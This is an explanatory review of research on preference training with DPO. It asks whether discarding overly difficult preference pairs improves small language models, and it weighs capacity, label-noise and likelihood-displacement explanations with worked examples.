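# Does removing overly difficult training examples improve the alignment of language models with limited capacity?

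## Preference training, and what makes a training pair difficult

Preference training is a late stage of building a language model, in which developers adjust the model towards the better of two answers to the same prompt. It follows pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to answer questions by imitating example responses. Preference training then teaches distinctions that imitation teaches poorly, such as which of two plausible answers is more helpful or more truthful. Researchers call the overall aim alignment.

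*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that some correctly labelled examples are too difficult for a given model and make it worse, so a small model does better without them. Other work on preference data has mostly assumed that correctly labelled examples are always worth having. The argument depends on capacity, meaning what a model can learn to represent in the given training. Most studies approximate capacity by the number of parameters, and the models in question have roughly 2 to 14 billion, which is small by current standards.

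### Preference pairs and where they come from

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one chosen and one rejected. In one pair that Gao and colleagues reproduce, the prompt asks whether two questions about how to determine the pH of rainwater are paraphrases of each other. The chosen response is yes, with a short reason. The rejected response includes descriptions of giggling and bouncing, and starts to explain pH meters.

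Many of the experiments on difficulty use the dataset from *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). It has 63,967 prompts, each with four responses drawn from a pool of 17 models ranging from GPT-4 to the much weaker Alpaca-7B. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a critique with an overall score. No human ranked the responses. DPO, the training method described below, needs pairs, so most studies use a "binarized" version with about 61,000 training pairs. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026), each pair consists of the best-scored response, labelled "chosen", and a random one of the other three, labelled "rejected".

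Some of the labels are wrong, and others depend on how the ratings are combined. Argilla, a data-annotation company, found responses that had received a scathing critique but the maximum overall score of 10, and traced the error to about 2,000 examples. When it ranked responses by the average of the four ratings instead of the overall score, the chosen response changed in about half of the cases. Argilla also publishes a smaller dataset of about 7,000 pairs, Argilla-dpo-mix-7k. Gao and colleagues treat it as the cleaner of the two and use it for several of their main experiments.

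### The DPO loss

Until 2023, the standard way to learn from preferences had two steps. Developers trained a separate reward model to predict which response people would prefer, then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-reward responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

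The derivation begins with the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a rater prefers one response to another is σ(difference in reward). Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. For any reward, the language model that best trades reward against drift has a known form: it multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(reward/β) and rescales. Rafailov and colleagues turned this formula around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities. One leftover term depends only on the prompt, and it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. What remains, for a prompt x with chosen response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, is:

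r(y) = β · log( π(y given x) / π₀(y given x) )

m = r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)

loss = −log σ(m)

In these formulas, π is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and π₀ is the probability under the starting model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. (The DPO literature often calls this copy the reference model, but Gao and colleagues use that name for something else, as explained below.) The implicit reward r(y) is the change in a response's log-probability due to training, scaled by β. The difference m is the implicit margin, which is positive when training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one.

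The constant β controls how far the model moves from its starting point. When β is large, a small change in log-probability already produces a large margin, so the loss flattens out early and the model stays close to its start. Gao and colleagues use a small value, 0.01. Suppose that during training the log-probability of the chosen response rises from −300 to −260 and that of the rejected response falls from −310 to −370. The changes are +40 and −60, the difference between them is 100, and multiplying by β gives a scaled margin of 1. The loss depends only on this difference, so the margin and the loss would be the same if the chosen response's log-probability had fallen by 20 and the rejected response's by 120.

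Even when the margin is positive, the model may still assign a higher probability to the rejected response than to the chosen one, because the margin measures how far training has shifted the model toward the chosen response, and the starting model may have strongly favored the rejected one. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reports that after DPO, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

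The loss also determines how strongly each pair pulls on the model. Its gradient, the direction and size of the update, is

−β · σ(−m) · ( ∇log π(y⁺ given x) − ∇log π(y⁻ given x) )

The final bracketed term raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) is a weight that differs from pair to pair.

| Scaled implicit margin m | Loss | Gradient weight σ(−m) |
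|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| +1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

DPO therefore gives the most weight to the pairs that the model gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues intended this, and found that a version without the weight could make the model degenerate. But it also means that a mislabelled or unlearnable pair has more influence as training goes on, because the weights on the pairs that the model has learned shrink. With β at 0.01, the effect builds slowly. A pair that has moved 40 log units in the wrong direction has a margin of −0.4 and a weight of only 0.60.

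### Measures of difficulty

At the first step of training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so every pair has a margin of zero and a loss of 0.69. Differences in difficulty appear only after some training. Gao and colleagues therefore define the learned step of a pair as the earliest training step after which the scaled margin stays above 0.4, for a pair the model does not train on. Harder pairs have later learned steps. Finding the learned step requires testing the model after every update, which takes a lot of computation, so for whole datasets they instead use validation loss, the DPO loss on a pair computed by models trained on other pairs. They call these scoring models reference models.

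Other researchers use the implicit margin itself but treat its sign differently. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) compute the margin with a model already trained on preferences and treat the pairs with the lowest margins, including negative ones, as the most difficult. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) use the absolute value, so a strong preference for the rejected response scores the same as an equally strong preference for the chosen one.

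For any single scoring model, validation loss falls as the signed margin rises, so the two measures rank pairs by difficulty in the same order. Yet Gao and colleagues discard the hardest pairs in that ranking, while Qi and colleagues keep them. Qi and colleagues justify their choice by the gradient weight, which they describe as greatest at a margin of zero. As the table above shows, that is true only if one ignores negative margins, because the weight keeps rising as the margin falls below zero. Qi and colleagues exclude negative margins from their argument as undesirable in well-aligned data, but their selection rule still admits pairs that have them.

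An external margin is the gap between the scores that a separate reward model gives to the two responses, so it does not depend on the model being trained. A small gap suggests that the responses are close in quality. The rating gap is calculated the same way, but the scores come from a rater such as GPT-4. Afzali and colleagues instead use a small language model, with at most about half a billion parameters. They train it on a fraction of the human labels, use it to score the remaining pairs, and treat the gap between its two scores as its confidence.

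Prompt difficulty is a property of the prompt rather than the pair. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measures it by sampling ten responses from the model, scoring them with a reward model and taking the mean. A low mean marks a hard prompt. A hard prompt can still yield an easy pair if one response is plainly worse than the other.

These measures pick out different pairs as difficult, so a claim about "difficult pairs" means little unless the measure is stated. Gao and colleagues divided pairs into easy, medium and difficult by validation loss and found that response lengths, reward-model margins and GPT-4 rating gaps overlapped heavily across the three groups. Huang and colleagues give an example in which the reward model's margin was 6.2 in favour of the chosen response, while the language model's implicit margin was −5.5. That pair is among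 the clearest in the data by external margin but among the hardest by signed implicit margin.

### Three reasons why a pair scores as hard

In the pair from Huang and colleagues, the language model was right. The label was wrong because the reward model had given the higher score to an incorrect answer. Gao and colleagues show similar cases among the pairs with the highest validation loss. One prompt asks for punctuation in a line about a ferry trip. The rejected response supplies the punctuated line, while the chosen response also rambles about fjords and glaciers. A model that has learned from thousands of other pairs to favour concise, relevant answers will rightly prefer the rejected response.

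A pair may also be hard because it needs a skill that the model lacks. Another of their examples asks for the sum of 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012. The chosen response is correct and the rejected one is off by a factor of about ten. Nothing is wrong with the label, but a small model that cannot do the addition has no way to see from the numbers why one response is better. (Even here there is a shortcut. The prompt asks for no commentary, and the rejected response adds some.)

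The two responses may also be nearly equal. Binarized UltraFeedback contains such pairs because the rejected response is chosen at random and is sometimes the second best of the four. In other cases the responses differ clearly, but which is better depends on what one values. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 conference abstract, used three automatic scorers to re-rank 500 UltraFeedback pairs. Two general-purpose reward models matched the dataset's labels 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, while a scorer trained for safety matched them only 45.2% of the time, slightly below chance. Such labels can be judged right or wrong only after deciding how to weigh helpfulness against safety.

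If a pair is difficult because the model lacks a skill, a larger model or better training would help. If the label is wrong, it needs correcting, and if the two responses are almost equally good, removing the pair does little harm. Validation loss only partly separates these cases. A scoring model that cannot distinguish two responses has a loss near 0.69, whether the difference is too hard for it to detect or does not exist. A loss far above 0.69 means that the model has learned to favour the rejected response, as one would expect if the label were wrong. But a model that cannot check a response's arithmetic may rely on a surface cue such as length, and if that cue favours the rejected response, a correctly labelled pair can get the same high loss as a mislabelled one.

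### The claim under test

Gao and colleagues state their principle in one sentence, which ends: "overly difficult examples hinder alignment, by exceeding the model's capacity." It breaks into three parts:

1. Preference pairs differ in difficulty, and the differences persist across training runs.
2. Training on the most difficult pairs makes the model worse, where one might have expected it merely to waste effort.
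3. The level of difficulty at which the harm begins rises with the model's capacity, so that larger models can use more of the same data.

Selective DPO, a filter built on this principle, ranks pairs by validation loss, keeps the easiest share and trains on it from easy to difficult. The claim is made only for DPO, not for reinforcement learning.

The claim is new because it links the effect of difficult examples to model capacity. Bad labels were already well known to do damage, and if the hardest examples were mostly mislabeled, filtering them out could help even if no model were "too small" for its data. Wrong labels alone give no obvious reason why a larger model could use a larger share of a dataset, although it might also resist them better.

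### Benchmarks, judges and answer length

Nearly all the evidence comes from three benchmarks that use a strong language model as the judge. Meng and colleagues describe the set-up below, and Gao and colleagues largely follow it.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Answers compared with | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, raw and length-controlled |
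| Arena-Hard | 500 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate |
| MT-Bench | 80 | none | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo | Rating from 1 to 10 |

A win rate is how often the judge prefers the model's answers to the baseline's. The baselines are old, but the benchmarks are still in use. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports all three, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge for most scores. Win rates from different judges are not comparable, and Gao and colleagues also change the judge in their analytical experiments, where a reward model called ArmoRM compares answers to the AlpacaEval prompts.

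The benchmarks also differ in how clearly they separate methods. When Meng and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model with nine preference methods, GPT-4's MT-Bench ratings all fell between 6.7 and 7.4, while length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 ran from 9.8% to 21.5%. All three benchmarks consist of general requests or technical problems, and none was built to test safety. In this literature, "better alignment" usually means higher scores from a judge model.

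Judges are also biased toward long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the same model's raw win rate rose from 22.9% when it was prompted to be concise to 64.3% when it was prompted to give as much detail as possible. The paper corrects for this by fitting a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model, the instruction and the difference in length, then setting that difference to zero. With the correction, the win rate rose only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the ranking of models came closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models. Arena-Hard as used here has no such correction. This matters for a filter on preference data because removing pairs can change the length of the remaining chosen responses, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to favour longer answers.

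## Theoretical arguments for and against removing difficult pairs

Training on a difficult pair could harm a model if the model lacks the capacity to learn it, if the label is wrong, or if the two responses are so alike that DPO lowers the probability of both. Some researchers argue instead that difficult pairs are the most valuable part of the data. These arguments depend on different assumptions about the model and the labels, and they imply removing different pairs.

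### Limited capacity

Gao and colleagues hypothesize that difficult examples "represent tasks beyond the model's current capabilities". That would explain why a model gains nothing from such pairs, but not why training on them makes it worse.

Suppose that a model can detect only one feature of a response, say whether it is well organised, and learns a single weight w for that feature. In most pairs the chosen response is the better organised one, so the scaled margin is w. In a share q of the pairs, the better organised response contains a wrong sum, and the rater has correctly chosen the messier one. The model cannot check sums, so these pairs look reversed to it, and their margin is −w. The average DPO loss is

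loss(w) = −(1 − q) · log σ(w) − q · log σ(−w)

It is lowest where σ(w) = 1 − q, which gives

w = ln((1 − q)/q)

The best weight w is about 2.2 if a tenth of the pairs look reversed (q = 0.1), and only 0.4 if four tenths do (q = 0.4). If no pairs looked reversed, the loss would keep falling as w grew. Pairs the model cannot learn therefore weaken a preference that is right for most pairs.

If there were no wrong sums and the rater had instead mixed up the labels in a share q of the pairs, the formula for the loss, its gradient and the best weight would all stay the same. For this model, correct but unlearnable pairs therefore act exactly like label noise.

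The two cases differ once the model gains the missing feature. Let a second weight v reward correct sums, and assume that the two responses in an ordinary pair do not differ on this feature. Ordinary pairs still have a margin of w, while the pairs with a wrong sum now have a margin of v − w. Any weights with v > w > 0 rank every pair correctly, so the conflict disappears. No such feature explains random labelling errors, so the conflict remains in a larger model unless it memorises the errors one by one. This is the best theoretical reason to expect that larger models can use more of the same data.

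The example also shows how removal can do harm. For any q below one half, the best w is positive, so the model ranks the ordinary pairs correctly whether or not the reversed ones are removed. Removing them only makes the model more confident, including on prompts where it is wrong. If q is 0.1 and removal raises w from 2.2 to 5, the average loss on the original mix of pairs rises from 0.33 to 0.51. Removal can help only if the test has a smaller share of reversed pairs than the training data, or if it rewards a stronger preference for the visible feature. Both might be true of a chat benchmark whose judge gives higher scores to well-organised answers.

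### DPO when the model cannot represent the true reward

The derivation of DPO assumes that the model can represent any probability distribution over responses. Real models have far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so they may be unable to express the reward behind the raters' choices. Statisticians call this misspecification. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO then settles on the closest reward that the model can express, where "closest" depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data.

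In their example, a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model starts by giving each a probability of one third. Its single parameter θ makes the probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so raising A's probability always lowers B's. Suppose that nearly all the preference pairs compare A with C. Raters mostly prefer A, so DPO raises θ, and B, the best response, becomes less likely. If β is 2, θ settles near 0.5, the probability of B drops from 0.33 to 0.19, and the average reward from 2 to about 1.88. The labels are sound, and more data of the same kind would not help. If most pairs had compared A with B, DPO would have lowered θ and made B the most likely response.

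This supports the premise that correct data can harm a limited model, but it does not support the filter. In the trained model, pairs that prefer A to C have a positive margin and count as easy, while pairs that prefer B to A have the most negative margin. Filtering by validation loss would therefore discard the few pairs that could have corrected the model and keep those that misled it. The general analysis also assumes a large β, whereas Gao and colleagues use a very small one.

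Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare DPO with the older two-stage method of reward modelling and reinforcement learning, assuming unlimited data. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the language model cannot represent the ideal behaviour, the two-stage method still finds the best behaviour the language model can represent, while DPO can end up with something worse. Collecting fresh pairs during training does not always close the gap. If only the reward model is limited, DPO does better. So when correct pairs do harm because of misspecification, DPO may be part of the cause, and a different training method might remove the harm without discarding any data.

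Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, study a model with a different limit. It can rank any single pair correctly, but it cannot give very different scores to two responses that mean nearly the same thing. On such a pair, the loss is almost the same whether the model's order is right or wrong, so a low loss does not guarantee a correct ranking. Requiring a minimum margin on every pair would restore a guarantee, but it would also force the model to learn nonexistent differences between near-synonyms. Mohri and Zhong instead scale the required margin with the difference in meaning, so near-identical pairs stay in the data but need only a small margin. They also prove that DPO's logistic loss gives weaker guarantees for models of limited capacity than some losses that penalise large errors more steeply.

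### Label noise and parameter shrinkage

The argument for removing difficult pairs does not depend on limited capacity. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the true reward of a response is a weighted sum of its features, and that the model could learn the right weights from clean labels. It also assumes that the labels are noisy. The rater judges each pair by its true margin plus a random error ζ, and so picks the better response with probability σ(true margin + ζ).

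The curve of σ flattens as the margin grows, so an error in favour of the better response raises the probability that the rater picks it by less than an equal error against it lowers that probability. If the true margin is 2, the rater picks the better response 88% of the time without error. If an error of +1 or −1 is added with equal chance, the rate becomes 95% or 73%, which averages to 84%. An error-free margin of 1.67 would produce the same rate, so a model that fits these labels will learn 1.67 instead of 2. Deng and colleagues call this parameter shrinkage. As the errors become very large, the labels become random and the best weights approach zero.

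Selecting pairs with large margins has the opposite effect, which Deng and colleagues call parameter inflation. An error rarely reverses a large margin, so few of the selected labels are wrong. The selection also favours pairs in which the error has the same sign as the true margin, which makes the preferences look stronger than they are. The resulting overestimate offsets the shrinkage, but not necessarily by the right amount. If the selected pairs are all consistent with one another, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, and Deng and colleagues note that training then needs regularisation or early stopping.

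The proof assumes that errors are small compared with the true margin. Shrinkage also may not matter much. If all the weights shrink by the same factor, the model still ranks responses in the same order, and the effect on a DPO-trained model is the same as that of a larger β, which developers could undo by lowering β. Systematic errors, such as raters consistently favouring long answers, do more lasting damage, but the proof does not cover them. It also does not include the model's capacity.

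### Likelihood displacement

DPO can also fail on correctly labelled pairs when the two responses are too similar. Because the loss depends only on the margin, it can fall while both responses become less probable. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a drop in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". In one experiment, they trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, which has about a billion parameters, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose.

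The cause is how a language model scores words. It turns the prompt into a vector, the hidden embedding, and scores each possible next word by the inner product of this vector with the word's own vector. A DPO update moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's vector. In a simplified example, the vectors are single numbers on a scale from disagreement to agreement: −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the difference is +1, so the update raises the hidden embedding by 1. The scores then change by −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". "No" rises relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" rises relative to both. If "Yes" had been chosen over "No", the update would have raised the score of "Yes" and lowered that of "No".

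The same reasoning applies to real embeddings, which have thousands of dimensions. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-word answers, the chosen word loses more probability the more closely its vector aligns with that of the rejected word. For longer responses, they derive a similarity score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). To compute it, they sum the hidden embeddings along each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen response's sum. They then trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different CHES scores, and the chosen responses lost more probability in sets with higher scores. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other nor the similarity of the final hidden embeddings predicted this loss.

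Displacement is harmless if the probability goes to responses as good as the chosen one. Razin and colleagues suggest that this is often the case in general instruction-following, since DPO usually improves models there. But when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The training pairs were the model's own responses, and for over 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate instead. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term for the chosen response also raised it, but by less.

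This is a strong argument for removing some correct pairs, but not because they exceed the model's capacity. With a single training pair, no other pairs compete for capacity, and the theory assumes the hidden embeddings can be adjusted freely. In the one-word experiments, the probability fell most in Llama-3-8B, the largest of the three models, from 0.99 to 0.03, although most of the lost probability went to other spellings of "yes".

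Researchers still disagree about what causes displacement. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several possible causes besides similarity, including the initial fine-tuning, limited capacity combined with many training examples, and a "squeezing effect". *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) attributes squeezing to the push against rejected responses, which dominates the gradient and concentrates probability on whichever word was already most likely. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that updates on single pairs raised the probability of the chosen response, as intended, but also that of responses with a similar meaning. The paper suggests that this spillover may cause displacement when a model trains on many related pairs at once.

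Once displacement starts, it tends to continue. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass through the data went on losing it in each of the next three. With the paper's modified version of DPO, the figure was 4.21%, so changing the loss can largely prevent this. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, blame displacement for the harm from pairs with a small rating gap, and report that the same pairs improve a model trained only to imitate the chosen responses. If they are right, the harm comes from combining these pairs with the DPO loss, and removing the pairs is only one way to prevent it.

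### The case for keeping small margins

Besides citing the gradient weight, Qi and colleagues argue for keeping pairs with low implicit margins because the model is least certain which response is better when the margin m is near zero. They measure this uncertainty by the entropy −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), where p = σ(m) is the probability that the model assigns to the rater's choice. Both reasons favour a margin of 0 over a margin of 3, but they conflict below zero, where the gradient weight keeps rising while the entropy falls.

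| Scaled implicit margin m | Gradient weight σ(−m) | Entropy | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| +1 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

At a margin of −3, the gradient weight is near its maximum, but the entropy is as low as at +3 because the model is confident in the opposite of the label. Under the entropy argument, the most useful pairs are therefore those with margins close to zero on either side, but the selection rule takes the pairs with the most negative margins first. Those pairs get the largest gradient weights, but a large weight helps only if the label is right and the model can learn from the pair. According to the noise and capacity arguments, these large weights are the source of the harm.

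A pair with a margin near zero can be uncertain but uninformative. For example, two identical responses have a margin of zero and maximum entropy, but a model learns nothing from them because their gradients cancel. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give a better measure for reward models that score a response by a weighted sum of its features. A pair's information about the weights (its Fisher information) is p(1 − p), shown in the last column, times the squared difference between the two responses' features. A pair is therefore informative when its outcome is uncertain and its responses differ substantially. Shen and colleagues recommend moderate differences in reward, and compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. Their formula assumes that the weighted sum can express the true reward and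 that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, so it does not apply to mislabelled or unlearnable pairs.

Qi and colleagues also usually score the pairs with one model and then train another, and all pairs have the same gradient weight when that training starts. The gradient argument applies to the trained model only if the same pairs are difficult for both models.

*DA-DPO* (2026), which presents a method for models that handle images as well as text, gives another reason to favour difficult pairs. It reports that ordinary DPO overfits the easy pairs and learns less and less from the hard ones, which makes the model worse on varied real-world inputs. The one-parameter example has the same weakness, because without the reversed pairs nothing stops the weight on the visible feature from growing.

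### General theories of data pruning

Theorists have also asked which examples to keep when training a simple classifier. In their models, a "teacher" labels points according to which side of a boundary they fall on, and a "student" of the same form learns from the labels. The closer a point is to the boundary, the harder it is. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) found that the best choice depends on the number of examples per parameter. When there are few, the student learns better from easy examples because it doesn't yet know roughly where the boundary is, but when there are many, it learns better from hard ones, which locate the boundary more precisely.

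Dohmatob (2026), in *Hard Way, The Only Way*, proves that when data are abundant, with P examples of N features each and P much larger than N, the best strategy is to keep only the 2N hardest examples. The error then shrinks in proportion to 1/P instead of 1/√P. When data are scarce, it is best to keep a share of the easiest examples, if the measure of difficulty is accurate. If the measure is poor, it is better to keep everything.

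Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, find that the best examples to keep also depend on label quality. If the share of data to keep is fixed, data is plentiful and difficulty is measured accurately, keeping the hardest examples is best when the labels are accurate, and keeping the easiest is best when the labels come from a poor teacher. This fits the noise argument for Selective DPO, but it addresses which examples to keep, not whether to discard any. When they compared keeping the hardest examples with keeping a random selection, using all the data gave the lowest error in every setting except the one with abundant data and accurate labels, or three of four.

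None of these results directly concerns limited capacity, because the student can always represent the teacher's boundary. If anything, they weigh against the claim of Gao and colleagues. For a fixed dataset, a model with more parameters has fewer examples per parameter, and the theory then favours easier examples. The comparison is loose, because a pre-trained language model has already learned most of what it needs, and its parameter count is a poor guide to how much preference training must teach it. Dohmatob and colleagues get closer to the capacity claim when they apply their theory to mathematical reasoning. They treat the language model itself as the teacher, so a more capable model should train on harder problems. However, their theorem is about the quality of the labels, not the capacity of the student.

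### Predictions that would tell the explanations apart

All three explanations of the harm predict that removing the right pairs improves a model, so a higher benchmark score after filtering doesn't show which explanation is correct. They differ on which pairs cause the harm and on what would happen if those pairs stayed in the training data.

| Explanation | Pairs responsible for the harm | Effect of a larger model | What should help without removing pairs |
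|---|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity | Correct pairs that need a missing skill | Less harm | Teaching the skill first |
| Label noise | Pairs with wrong labels | Little change, unless it memorises errors | Correcting the labels |
| Likelihood displacement | Pairs with similar responses | No clear prediction | Adding a term that rewards imitation of the chosen response |

The clearest test of the capacity claim would be to train models of several sizes on difficult pairs whose labels a reliable judge has confirmed. If the pairs harm small models and help large ones, capacity is the likely reason. Adding deliberately wrong labels at each size would show how much better larger models tolerate label noise.

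Swapping the labels of the hardest pairs is an easier test to run, but it cannot show whether those pairs do harm because they are mislabelled or because the model lacks the capacity to learn them. In the one-parameter example, the swap makes both mislabelled pairs and correct but unlearnable pairs agree with the visible feature, so the weight recovers in either case. If swapping does not help, that is evidence against the simplest form of both explanations.

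To check for displacement, researchers can track the probability of the chosen responses during training. If a model gets worse while these probabilities hold steady, displacement is not the cause. The harmful pairs' position in the ranking also helps identify the cause, since pairs with near-identical responses should have a validation loss close to 0.69 and pairs that look reversed should have a much higher one. A similar split can test Qi and colleagues' argument. If uncertainty makes a pair valuable, pairs with margins near zero should improve a model more than the same number of pairs with strongly negative margins.

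Whether filtering appears to help also depends on the test prompts. If filtering works by strengthening a preference for visible features, the filtered model should score higher on general chat benchmarks and lower on prompts that resemble the discarded pairs.

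## Ranking pairs by validation loss: the measurements and the procedure

Selective DPO is based on the observation that separate DPO runs learn the same preference pairs in roughly the same order. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that each pair has its own difficulty, and they use validation loss to estimate it for every pair in a dataset.

### The order in which models learn pairs

The study tracked 300 test pairs from binarized UltraFeedback over 40 training runs. The runs covered four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, each trained ten times on different subsets of the data with different random seeds. None of the models was trained on the test pairs.

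For each pair in each run, Gao and colleagues recorded the learned step, after which the pair's margin stays above 0.4. A pair that crosses this threshold and falls back does not yet count as learned. For example, if the only measured margins were 0.2 at step 100, 0.5 at step 200, 0.3 at step 300 and 0.6 at step 400, and the margin stayed above 0.4 afterwards, the learned step would be 300, the last step at which the margin was too low.

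A margin of 0.4 corresponds to a loss of 0.51 and a 60% probability under the model that a rater would prefer the chosen response.

Learned steps ranged from 1 to 948. When Gao and colleagues sorted the 300 pairs by average learned step, the same pairs tended to come early or late across runs. They measured this agreement with Spearman's rank correlation and Jaccard similarity. Spearman's rank correlation compares two complete rankings, and is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Jaccard similarity compares only the harder half of each ranking, dividing the number of pairs in both halves by the number in at least one. Jaccard similarity was high for each model. Two halves picked at random would have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.33, and two halves that shared 80% of their pairs would have 0.67.

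Some of this agreement comes from shared training data. Two random halves of a dataset, drawn independently, have about half of their pairs in common, and the overlap here may have been larger. If the runs used batches of 64 pairs, as in the paper's later experiments on difficult pairs, 948 updates would cover about 60,700 pairs, nearly the whole dataset, unless the runs passed through smaller subsets more than once.

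### Earlier findings on learning order

Both measures of difficulty come from research on image classifiers. *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020) studied the "implicit curriculum", the order in which a network learns examples when they are presented in random order. Under random ordering, measures of difficulty such as the loss and the step at which the network learned an example agreed closely. But the order of learning also depended on the training sequence, since networks that saw the hardest images first also learned harder images first. Gao and colleagues reduce this problem by measuring only held-out pairs, so a pair's own place in the training sequence cannot affect its score.

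Language models also learn tasks in a fairly stable order, although how closely the order matches across models depends on what counts as learned. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares the order in which tasks emerge during training across 36 pairings of models. When a task counted as learned once performance reached 0.5, the mean rank correlation was 0.86. When it counted as learned at half of the maximum performance, the mean was 0.53, and one pairing had a correlation of 0.09. With an absolute threshold, a task on which every model stays weak counts as late for all of them, no matter how early they began to improve.

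The learned step also uses an absolute threshold, so part of the agreement between runs may reflect how large a pair's margin becomes by the end of training rather than when the model learns the pair. A relative threshold, set at half of each pair's own final margin, might show a less stable order.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tested whether models learn examples in a similar order when the training data changes. They trained two models on the same synthetic task with different mixtures of easy and hard examples, and compared the 5,955 test examples that both models learned during the observed part of training. The examples' positions in the two orders had a correlation of 0.87. The agreement was weaker for examples learned late, so Wang and colleagues take only the broad order from a single run and group examples into bins. If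 preference pairs behave the same way, a ranking is least precise among the harder pairs, which are the ones a filter might discard.

### From learned step to validation loss

Finding the learned steps for half of UltraFeedback (about 30,500 pairs) would take nearly 29 million scores in a single run of 948 updates. Computing validation loss takes only one score per pair from each finished model.

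Gao and colleagues average a pair's DPO loss over the K reference models that did not train on it:

VL = (1/K) · Σ −log σ(m_k)

where m_k is the pair's scaled margin under reference model k, measured against the same starting model as in ordinary DPO. The pair has to be unseen because a model can memorise the label of a pair that it trains on, which would lower the loss even if the label were wrong.

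Across the 300 test pairs, average validation loss and average learned step correlated at 0.926, 0.923, 0.934 and 0.928 for the four models. Validation loss is therefore a good substitute for the learned step, but because both measures come from the same margins, it is not independent evidence that difficulty exists. If each pair's margin grows at its own constant rate s, the pair crosses the threshold at step 0.4/s and has a margin of s · T after T steps. A faster-growing pair has an earlier learned step and a lower final loss, so the two rankings are identical for all pairs that cross the threshold. The high correlations mostly show that margins grow fairly steadily.

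The comparison also covers only one dataset, while the filter is later used on others, and it averages over more runs than Selective DPO, which uses three scores per pair. Half of the smaller Argilla-dpo-mix-7k dataset is about 3,500 pairs, so a reference model trained on that half with a batch size of 64 gets only about 55 updates.

### Possible causes of a stable order

A stable order shows that some pairs are consistently learned late regardless of the random seed, but it does not show why. Suppose raters had swapped the labels in a random tenth of the pairs, and every model could learn every real distinction in the data. In each run, the model would learn the correct preferences and give the mislabelled pairs negative margins, so they would rank last. The order would be very stable, and validation loss would closely match the learned step, even though no pair exceeded any model's capacity.

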